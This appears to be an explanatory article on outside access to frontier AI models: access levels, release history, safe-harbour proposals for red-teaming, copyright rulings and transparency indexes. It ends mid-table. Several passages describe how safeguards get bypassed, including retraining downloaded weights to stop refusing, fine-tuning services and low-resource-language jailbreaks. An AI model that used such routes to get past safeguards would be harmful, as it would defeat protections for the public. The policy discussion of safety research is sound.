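# Public and Research Access to Frontier AI Systems

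## What access and transparency mean for frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single model can write, program, translate, read images and work through scientific problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as those no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Access is what people outside these companies can do with the models or find out about them. Transparency, as Brundage and colleagues narrowly define it, is information that a company discloses to everyone. Both are in dispute partly because training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so outsiders who want to examine one can rarely build it themselves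 and have to ask the company that did.

### How a company holds and serves a model

A modern AI model is a network of simple computing units, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength called a weight. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a very large file of weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it, run the model on suitable hardware, observe what happens inside the model and train it further.

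Most leading companies keep the model file private and run the model on computers they control. A person types into an app, or a customer's software sends a request through an API, an interface between programs. The company can add its own instructions, filter the request, run the model, screen the answer and log the exchange, but it sends back only the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, therefore distinguishes the model from the system around it. In its example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing.

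Developers build safeguards into the model by training it to decline certain requests, and they add filters and monitoring around it. A company that serves its own model can quickly tighten a filter or close an account. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters and train it to stop refusing requests, and no one can recall the downloaded copies.

A company may also serve a model only to its own staff. It may keep a helpful-only version, without the training that makes the model refuse, for internal tests. It may also sell one model in two forms, as Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes. Fable 5 is for general use and blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a few trusted partners.

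### Four meanings of "access"

Use access lets people apply a model to their own tasks, as when a lawyer has a chatbot summarise a contract or a hospital builds a note-taking tool on an API. Study access is the set of permissions and tools that people need to investigate the model itself. Customers and researchers may use the same interface, but researchers also need the same version to remain available so that others can repeat their experiments, enough queries for their statistics to be meaningful, and a way to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. They also provoke bad behaviour on purpose, which can look exactly like abuse to the company. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that most developers fell short on several of these counts: they were not open enough about version changes, researchers often could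 not access the filters or the base models (models before the training that turns them into assistants), and existing promises of legal protection might not be enough to stop fear of lawsuits from deterring research.

The third meaning is possession of the weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, then use it offline with confidential records or adapt it to a language that the developer neglected. But most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training code, so the holder still cannot check what the model learned from. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that attackers need substantial computing power and skill to run and retrain the largest models. University laboratories face the same limit.

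Finally, a developer can give outsiders information about a model without giving them access to it. Developers usually do this in a system card, a document that reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Readers depend on the company's account. Brundage and colleagues object that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They also think that many details should stay confidential, so they want auditors to see information that the public does not. "Transparency" can refer to public reporting of this kind, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also uses the word for private disclosure to a regulator, so two people who call a company transparent may mean different things.

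These four do not always occur together in practice. *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (Gizchina, 2026) reported that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an internal "Model 2" that outperformed Mythos 5. The public knew about the model but could not use it. When a developer releases a model's weights with little documentation, the public can use the model but knows little about it. A demand for "more access" is therefore hard to judge unless it specifies the kind of access.

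### How deep study access goes

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses terms from software testing to sort research access by how much of the system a researcher can see. The table follows this scheme except in where it places retraining, and the example questions are illustrative.

| Type of access | What the researcher has | A question it can answer |
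|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, nothing more | Does the model give forbidden instructions if I reword the request? |
| Grey-box | The same, plus some internal information or limited retraining | How likely was a harmful answer that did not come up in my sample? |
| White-box | The weights, internal activity and architecture | Which internal mechanism produces this biased answer? |
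| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, logs, internal test results | Did the model meet these test questions during training? |

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software then draws one. A black-box researcher sees only the fragment drawn, while a grey-box researcher can also see the probabilities, including that of a dangerous continuation that is rare in any one sample but would turn up among millions of users. With white-box access, a researcher can also follow the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer, and can calculate which change to an input will break a safeguard instead of guessing. Outside-the-box access instead covers the model's history and surroundings, such as whether test questions were in its training data. If they were, a high test score means little, and this is hard to find out from the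 model alone.

The boundaries between access levels are less firm than a table suggests. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, as a white-box technique. But OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its API without giving them the weights, so this limited form fits better under grey-box access. Brundage and colleagues also count the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, as grey-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an extra that sometimes comes with black-box access. Readers of an evaluation report therefore need a list of what the testers received, since they can learn little from the label alone.

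Researchers can study a model in depth without having a copy of its weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which researchers can run any analysis they like on the model through a controlled channel but cannot take the weights away. This is one form of structured access, which means controlled access through an interface or a secure setting, matched to the user and the purpose.

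Access also varies in ways other than depth. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model from information about it and time to work. Two outside testers, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The version of the model matters too. An evaluator who can only query a helpful-only model may learn more about its dangerous abilities than one who sees the output probabilities of the public product, because the public product's refusals hide what the model can do.

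### From GPT-2 to the unreleased models of 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four sizes, with 124 million weights. The company feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It released the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full 1.5 billion version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account, explains that the nine months gave the company time to study each size before releasing the next, and gave everyone else time to adapt. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the model under legal agreements or through a secure interface, an early case of study access without general release.

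OpenAI reported minimal evidence of misuse, but this finding is limited because the company monitored public forums and conceded that it could not easily see what states or skilled criminals were doing. Withholding GPT-2 was also becoming less effective. Students at Brown University had published a similar model, and a student in Munich had replicated GPT-2 and then decided not to publish it.

With GPT-3, in June 2020, OpenAI changed course and sold access through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would pay for research, the models were too large for most organisations to run, and a company can cut off an API customer who does harm but cannot stop misuse of a downloaded model. Commercial interest and caution both favoured the API, so it is hard for an outsider to tell how much each mattered. The API also let OpenAI decide which researchers could study the model. Its academic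 programme began with a very small number of researchers and drew tens of thousands of applicants. OpenAI (2024) later gave an example in favour of the API. Together with Microsoft, it had caught and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using its models, which it could not have done if they had been running the weights on their own machines.

Other developers published their weights. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days, according to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The larger shift came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 on a number of tests. Alibaba's Qwen models spread widely, and in August 2025 OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The *International AI Safety Report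 2026* put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. By August 2026, the UK institute measured a gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Release of the most capable models became narrower. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its ability to find software flaws, as Willison described in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, treats such restrictions as a continuation of the staged release of 2019. Unlike the 2019 stages, which ended with the weights on the internet, those of 2026 widened a circle of approved users.

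Besides the restricted models, there are others that no outsider can use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources. According to a Chinese summary of that article, 凤凰网's *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告* (2026), both companies hold models far stronger than their public ones and have trouble establishing that the stronger models are safe enough to release. Consistent with this account, the summary also reports that a mathematician at Anthropic worked out a line of proof for the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. The model access gap is the difference between what a developer's staff can use and what everyone else can use. In *Model access for third parties*, Cleo Nardo guesses that the lag is three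 to six months.

### Who asks for access, and what they want

Academics mostly want access to study models already on the market. Bucknall and Trager interviewed AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* and found that lack of access often limited the researchers' work, but that the access they needed varied greatly by research area. The paper proposes a special "research API".

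External evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, want access before release, with deeper tools, more information and more time. Companies give them access voluntarily, so evaluators have a reason to stay on good terms with those companies, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Safety groups outside the companies have begun to ask to use the strongest internal models for their own research. Nardo argues that if AI speeds up research, anyone who has only an older model falls further behind each month. Journalists mainly want information, and want staff to be able to speak without losing their jobs.

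Companies that build on frontier models want reliable access at an affordable price, and some want weights they can adapt. Security firms want models that refuse less often, because looking for a flaw involves much the same work whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. Insurers and investors want evidence checked by someone other than the developer.

Governments want early access to models and the power to examine them. In June 2026 the United States arranged a voluntary preview of certain models ahead of any other partner, and the EU's AI Office has statutory powers to demand information and to evaluate models. Countries without a frontier developer worry more about supply, particularly since a US export directive the same month led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Ordinary users want a tool that works, keeps their data private and does not harm them. Few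 will read a system card, but polling that Brundage and colleagues cite suggests that Americans prefer evaluation by independent experts to self-assessment by companies, and even to government testing.

Out of these wants come seven positions, and many people hold more than one:

- Outside researchers should be free to test the models that the public already uses, without risking a ban or a lawsuit.
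- Companies should publish what they know about their models' abilities, risks and safeguards, including models they have not released.
- Developers should release the weights, and preferably the training data and code, so that no company decides who may examine AI or build on it.
- Safety researchers outside the companies should have the same models as the staff inside, at about the same time.
- Access should depend on who the user is, what the work is for and how secure the setting is, with many steps between nothing and everything.
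- Some models are dangerous enough that developers should hold them back until safeguards work or defenders have had time to prepare.
- A company that has paid for a model may keep it closed, because wide access costs staff time, exposes trade secrets and lets rivals train cheaper models on its outputs.

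## The case for independent research on deployed models

Anyone with an account can question a model that a company sells, but the company decides who keeps an account. Academics, journalists and campaigners want to test these models without needing the developer's permission. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for letting them. It considers red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws, only for models the public already uses. Its 23 authors draw partly on their own trouble with bans and unclear rules, so they have first-hand knowledge of the problem but also a stake in how it is resolved.

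### What outsiders add

The outside testers whom developers invite depend on the company's goodwill. Longpre and colleagues quote a statement by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and a dozen other groups: "Companies cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework." The artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus found that Midjourney, an image generator, had what they called a "visual plagiarism problem". The company was already facing a copyright lawsuit and had little reason to commission that study. It banned Southen's accounts repeatedly, kept the fees, and added to its terms a threat of legal action against users who try to infringe copyright. This is a single case, and Southen is one of Longpre's 22 co-authors, but a developer's own testers would be slow to publish such a finding.

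The second argument is that independent research brings in wider expertise. OpenAI acknowledged that the outsiders it invited to test GPT-4 before release were mostly English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain. After release, other researchers found that commercial models' safeguards were weaker when people wrote in languages with little training text, and that people could remove safeguards through the companies' own fine-tuning services. This is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it, because a company can also widen its own panel, as OpenAI did when it later recruited a more varied network of testers. But a company will find it harder to invite someone to look for a problem that nobody there has thought of.

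Independent researchers are not necessarily neutral. A striking failure is easier to publish than an uneventful test, so other people need to be able to repeat outsiders' work as well as the company's. Longpre and colleagues found companies' reports on their own red teaming largely impossible to reproduce. Open testing would help with that, but commercial models keep changing. For example, OpenAI's DALL-E and Google's Gemini added text to users' prompts to make pictures of people more diverse, so anyone who measured bias in the models at that time also measured the effect of the added text. Replication therefore requires the company's help as well as the freedom to test, because only the company can keep a version available and disclose its filters. A special research interface would not always solve the problem. In their 2024 study, which Mozilla supported, Esme Harrington and Mathias Vermeulen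 warn that a company may serve a slightly different model there from the one the public gets.

Finally, some harms appear only in use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives several reasons: inputs drift away from the data developers tested on, users change their behaviour in response to the system, and people find uses nobody planned. One of its cases is COMPAS, a program US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reporters examined it after deployment and found that its false positives, people wrongly marked as likely to reoffend, disproportionately affected Black defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. The reporters had raised a question that the developer's measure left out, but each side was right by its own measure of fairness,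 and testing could not settle which measure should count.

COMPAS is a much simpler system than a chatbot, and people who argue from harms in use sometimes overlook that their argument also justifies access to usage records. A researcher who sends prompts learns how the model answers researchers. Learning how months of conversation affect a lonely user, or how often people ask for medical advice, requires records of actual use, which a promise not to ban testers doesn't provide.

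### What stood in the way in 2024

Harrington and Vermeulen examined six developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. All six prohibited harmful output in their terms of service, which meant that many safety tests broke the rules by design. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, although OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. They found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they reviewed.

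Cost was a less visible obstacle. Serious testing requires sending large numbers of prompts automatically, which free accounts do not allow. Four of the six developers offered researchers subsidised access. Decisions took about four to six weeks at OpenAI and about four at Anthropic. Some developers also donated to the National AI Research Resource, a US government pilot that passes computing power and credits on to researchers. OpenAI gave $1.25 million in credits for work on safety, evaluation and effects on society. Anthropic also gave credits, but not for research on model safety.

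Companies also steered the choice of projects. OpenAI and Cohere published lists of the topics that interested them most, and applicants had to describe their plans. Longpre and colleagues report a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped, and that some applicants never heard back. In response, researchers did much of their work on Meta's Llama 2, which they could download and attack on their own machines without the risk of losing an account. That made sense for them, but it meant that the attention a model got depended on the rules of access as well as the number of people at risk.

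No one knows how much research these obstacles have prevented. Longpre and colleagues based their account on informal talks with colleagues, and they concede that it leaves out everyone who had already been deterred. Companies have also relaxed their restrictions at least once. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models for a large public red-teaming event, with generous limits and no bans for forbidden prompts. The organisers used secured laptops and a set procedure for reporting flaws. The event shows that a company can suspend its penalties when it knows who is testing and where.

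OpenAI extended its existing promise to security researchers to cover "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the safe harbour proposal. Even so, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), which shares six authors with the proposal, repeated that February that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) compared seven companies that July. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu had published the weights of frontier models, so anyone with the hardware could test those without an account. Google and xAI had published weights only for less advanced models. OpenAI sold a public service for retraining its models through rewards, and Anthropic had given one researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research the same access as an employee. These arrangements allow deeper research, but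 they do little for a researcher with no ties to the company who wants to test Claude or Gemini and fears a ban, because the most generous access, Anthropic's, went to someone the company had picked.

### The two safe harbours

A safe harbour, an idea from computer security, is a company's promise not to pursue hackers who look for holes in its systems, provided that they follow its rules. By 2024 several AI developers had made such promises, but only for ordinary security flaws, such as those that let someone break into other people's accounts. The promises did not cover jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, or tests for hate speech and misinformation. Longpre and colleagues would extend the promise to research on any behaviour that the usage policy forbids, and they split it into two parts.

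Under the legal safe harbour, the company would promise not to sue over good-faith research. The two US statutes that matter most are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets a company sue people who use its computers without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works. The company would declare good-faith research authorised under the first, give up claims under the second, and waive the parts of its own terms that restrict it. In return, researchers would test only the systems that the policy names, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not reserve the right to be the only judge of good faith, as Anthropic and Meta had done.

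A company can waive only its own legal claims, and in some countries generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues therefore also ask governments for clear guidance and, where appropriate, protection from prosecution. Testers also can't be sure how much they risk under the US anti-hacking law. In *Van Buren* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to use a database do not break that law by using it for an improper purpose. Harrington and Vermeulen infer that prompting a model through a valid account is arguably only a breach of contract, but they think the uncertainty alone is enough to deter researchers.

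The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' access to the model. A company that has promised not to sue can still close a researcher's account, and researchers whose other projects depend on the same model may fear that more than a lawsuit. Under the safe harbour, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith testing, and would restore accounts it had closed by mistake.

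Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to distinguish researchers from other users. In the first, the developer delegates vetting to universities, public bodies or nonprofits. Each approves its own researchers, receives its own API keys and takes responsibility for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan already acts as such an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. In the second, the company still decides whom to admit, but researchers can appeal a suspension. The appeal would have published criteria and a deadline, and researchers would receive a decision with reasons, ideally from an independent reviewer. Researchers could register their plans beforehand so that the reviewer can compare an account's activity with the plan. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of the first approach, which is that a company could choose very few partners and exclude its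 critics.

### The request for a copyright exemption

Researchers also sought legal protection directly. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, may grant temporary exemptions from section 1201. Security researchers already have one, and in 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another that would let researchers get around access controls on generative AI to study bias. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), the exemption would also have covered sharing the findings and methods. A group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of such testing, joined the effort, and the Department of Justice and members of Congress wrote in favour of protecting AI research.

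In October 2024 the Register, Shira Perlmutter, advised against the exemption. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that her advice differed from that of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which she must consult. The Librarian followed her advice in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

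Perlmutter's reasons, set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), were more favorable to researchers than the outcome. She found that their usual methods do not appear to violate section 1201. A banned researcher who opens a new account still logs in with valid credentials, and most district courts do not count that as circumvention. A researcher who hits a rate limit and then spaces out requests is complying with the limit. A jailbreak prompt passes through the system like any other prompt and disables nothing. Perlmutter also worried that an exemption might do harm by implying that similar work outside its terms was illegal.

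Perlmutter also tested the claim that fear of section 1201 deters research, and found little evidence for it. One team in the record had tried jailbreak prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bing and Bard without reporting any trouble. Only Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts on its chatbot, Ernie, so the team ran a smaller experiment there. The Hacking Policy Council had cited the paper by Longpre and colleagues as evidence of a chilling effect, but Perlmutter noted that it contained no example of a study that section 1201 had stopped. She thought the companies' control of their own platforms did hinder research, but that no copyright exemption could change that.

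Abandoned studies leave few traces, so the scarcity of evidence that researchers were deterred does little to show that they weren't. Still, the ruling suggests that the technical safe harbour is the more important half of the proposal, because the harms researchers could document were lost accounts and lost fees, which call for that kind of protection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, written from the petitioners' side, points out that anyone threatened under section 1201 can now cite the Register's reasoning. It adds that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act still applies, and that breaking encryption for research unrelated to security probably remains illegal.

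Petitions for the next round closed on 24 August 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Supporters have until 7 December to submit their evidence, and any exemptions granted would start in October 2027.

### A shared promise for companies

The law has no exemption for this research, so researchers' protection depends on what companies promise. HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for outsiders to report security flaws to companies, launched a standard promise, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, on 20 January 2026. Older disclosure rules fit AI testing badly, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. The new text defines good-faith AI research and treats it as authorised, and a company that adopts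 it agrees not to take legal action over such research. The company also agrees to support researchers if a third party pursues them over authorised work, and may show a banner on its HackerOne profile, as CyberScoop reported.

This comes close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, and researchers can read one common text instead of a different policy for every company. But it binds only the companies that sign up, so researchers have to check whether each developer has done so. HackerOne also has a commercial interest in more testing of this kind.

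### Would bad actors claim protection?

The obvious objection is that criminals will call themselves researchers. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon could invoke the safe harbour, and a company that hesitated to close the account would lose time in stopping them.

Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on researchers' conduct rather than a label. People who break the law, fail to report to the company or publish a dangerous exploit early would be found ineligible afterwards, and would be as liable as they are now. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, an older promise for security research, similarly excludes research done for extortion and refers disputes over good faith to common practice in the field.

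This reply is convincing for lawsuits, because a court looks back at what someone did, and a person who acted in bad faith gains nothing by having claimed to be a researcher. It is less convincing for account bans, which are useful because they work immediately. If the harm lies in the model's answer itself, a finding of bad faith a month later does not undo it. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling researchers from malicious users is the hard part of the technical safe harbour, so they turn to vetting in advance.

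But vetting weakens their own argument, because the more a scheme relies on institutions to keep criminals out, the less of the wider expertise it lets in. An approved university can vouch for its staff and students, but an artist like Southen has nobody to do so. Harrington and Vermeulen note that European legal definitions of a researcher, which depend on membership of a research organisation, may exclude groups that also campaign. A sensible compromise might require vetting only for the few subjects where a single answer could do great damage, such as biological weapons, and rely on appeals for bias, copyright and most other work.

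### Reporting a flaw

Researchers who find a problem must still decide whom to tell. Longpre and colleagues describe people who were unsure whether to warn the company first or whether to publish the prompts that worked. Some shared their results only with close contacts, which kept dangerous details private but prevented others from checking the work or learning of the problem.

The 90-day rule comes from software security, where these questions were settled long ago. The person who finds a flaw tells the vendor, and the vendor has 90 days to write a patch before the finder may publish. Flaws in AI models fit this routine less well. Companies have generally written their disclosure policies for security holes, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy observes, so a report of discrimination or fake intimate images may fall outside them. One attack may also work on several companies' models.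 A study in the copyright record tested adversarial prompts on ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Bard, and a private report to one developer would have left the other two uninformed. And there may be no patch to wait for, since developers may never be able to make a model refuse every harmful request.

The Hacking Policy Council has proposed eventually extending the security norms to reports of misaligned behaviour, including time to fix the problem before publication and no retaliation against the finder. The case for no retaliation easily extends to these reports. The waiting period needs more thought. Waiting 90 days to publish is reasonable for a jailbreak that helps attackers, but if a chatbot gives some of its users worse advice than others, those users have an interest in knowing now.

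### Data on how people use chatbots

Researchers also want to know what people do with these systems. Without usage data, they can show that a chatbot can give dangerous medical advice, but not how many people ask for it each month. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found that none of the six developers shared usage trends. The companies had the records, because they log prompts and search them for abuse. Researchers asked them to sort the uses into categories and publish the results to inform other research and policy.

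The objection to this research is privacy, which is a stronger objection here than for social media, where most posts are meant for others to see. Conversations with a chatbot are private and may contain a diagnosis or a company's plans, and providers often promise in their policies to keep them private. Removing a user's name does not always protect them, because the text itself may reveal who they are.

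A developer could publish only totals, such as the share of conversations about health. No transcript would leave the company, but the findings would not be independent, because outsiders would have to trust its categories and counting. Vetted researchers could instead work with the records under strict controls. EU law on very large online platforms offers a partial model for this. Harrington and Vermeulen favour a third route alongside these, in which users donate their own conversations. In research on social media, data that outsiders collected themselves proved more reliable than data the platforms supplied. Donation also respects consent, at least the donor's. Its weakness is that people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis, or for something they are ashamed of, are probably the least willing to donate, and their conversations matter most for the study of harm.

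## The case for public disclosure

The case for public disclosure is that AI companies owe information to everyone their models affect, as well as to users, whether or not they give those people access to the models. People need an account, and usually some skill, to test a chatbot or donate their conversations to research, and many of those affected have neither. They may include a novelist whose books went into the training data, or a household whose electricity costs more because of new data centres. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) call transparency an "essential public good" that helps to govern the companies, limit harm and keep markets competitive. They do not expect market forces to supply it on several subjects.

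The heads of the leading companies also say they support public disclosure. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who wants the company to be "extremely transparent", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote in September 2026 that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Ritchie worries that such promises are easy to put off.

### What companies would publish

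Training data comes first on most lists of what developers should disclose. Advocates want to know which datasets, websites and licensed archives a developer used, whether it trained on its customers' conversations, and what it paid the people who wrote or labelled examples. Authors could then find out whether a company had used their work, and researchers could judge whether a model's training data had included the questions used to test it.

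Ritchie proposes starting with computing power because companies already know how much they used for each model and could publish the figure right away, whereas a system for reporting incidents takes time to build. Related figures cover energy, water, carbon emissions and money.

Test results need enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. Incident reports would cover misuse, security breaches and failures that hurt someone. Usage figures would show how many people rely on a model, where they live and what they ask it to do.

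The last subject is internal deployment, the use of a model by a company's own staff. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and a model that works on the company's own code can do damage there before it has any customers. The public also learns of such models only through disclosure, as with the "Model 2" in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out that publishing the weights does not guarantee any of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data required by the standard definition of open source.

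### How the transparency index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities started in October 2023, measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the general-purpose models on which people build other products. The index consists of 100 questions, called indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 are about what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. The model itself, including its tests, safeguards and release, accounts for 30, and the other 36 are about what happens afterwards, such as use, monitoring and effects on society.

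For that edition the team asked 23 companies to answer the questions about their flagship model, and seven did. The team wrote reports for six more from public documents, with help from a search program built on Claude. Two members scored each answer separately, agreed 89% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies then had a week to respond, and their corrections and new disclosures raised scores by almost ten points on average.

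Companies earn points for disclosing information, regardless of what it reveals. A company that discloses poor pay for data workers scores as well as one that discloses good pay. A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks a figure and naming the supplier that has it. A high score therefore shows that a company is forthcoming, but doesn't indicate whether its model is safe.

Participation in Stanford CRFM's transparency index is voluntary, and fewer companies now take part. The index's official page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 74% of the companies the index team contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The index team scored Anthropic and xAI even though they declined, because it considered them too important to leave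 out. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia also declined but received no score, and so avoided the risk of a low one.

### The results of December 2025

The thirteen companies averaged 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to businesses. The best-known developers were in the middle, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, OpenAI at 35 and DeepSeek at 32. Meta fell from 60 to 31, and the French company Mistral fell from 55 to 18. The image generator Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI tied for last place with 14.

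Companies said least about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects on society. They earned 15% of the available points on average for disclosing properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. Ten of the thirteen companies disclosed none of the key facts about environmental impact. The developers whose models used the most computing power, by outside estimates, were also the most secretive about it.

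Wan and colleagues attribute some of this silence to lawsuits. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, and a published list of sources could help future plaintiffs. Companies also cite trade secrets. But the index's team concludes that disclosure is mostly a matter of choice, because IBM earned all 34 points for what went into its model while Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

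IBM is a weak comparison for frontier developers. It put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, a small fraction of what a frontier model costs, so it has less to protect. Its customers are businesses that take on legal risk when they build on a model and want to know what is in it. No frontier developer scored above 46. The index covered five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five scored between 31 and 46. That looks more like the result of shared incentives than of five separate choices, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

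### How much of the fall is real

Companies' behaviour changed less than the 17-point drop suggests. The 2025 edition scored a different group of companies, and the nine that appear in both years fell by only five or six points on average. Most of the rest of the drop came from adding Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5. The companies that left the index had also scored above average in 2024.

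The changed questions could account for much of what remains. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and the team reworked the other 36, making several stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of a model's capabilities, even one as vague as "text generation", but now it has to list the specific abilities it trained for. All nine companies also wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the team had to write those for Anthropic and Mistral, and the team's reports scored about half as high as the companies' own. Nobody can separate these effects without rescoring the 2024 answers under the 2025 rules.

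Some companies disclosed less, regardless of how they were scored. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta named the type of chip it used but no longer disclosed how many, and it published no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral's score fell partly because its flagship changed from an open-weight model to a closed one. But IBM and Writer gained 31 and 16 points, respectively, under the stricter questions. There is good evidence that a few large companies became more secretive, and much weaker evidence of a decline across the industry.

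The December 2025 edition was still the latest in early December 2026. It describes models that their developers have long since replaced, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, and it came out before the first American disclosure law took effect.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses the index's oldest gap, training data, by requiring developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the data they train on, following a template from the EU's AI Office. The duty applies even to developers that have not signed the EU's code of practice, and the EU has been able to impose penalties under the Act since 2 August 2026. Wan and colleagues matched their questions about data to the template's categories and expect scores to rise as a result. The Act requires little other public disclosure. The code only encourages its signatories to consider publishing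 the documents they prepare for regulators, and Mistral scored 18 on the index despite signing the code in full.

In the United States, the states acted before the federal government. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, reports that three states have enacted disclosure laws for frontier models. The table draws on Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the three laws with a federal proposal, and on Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

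| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident to the state | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
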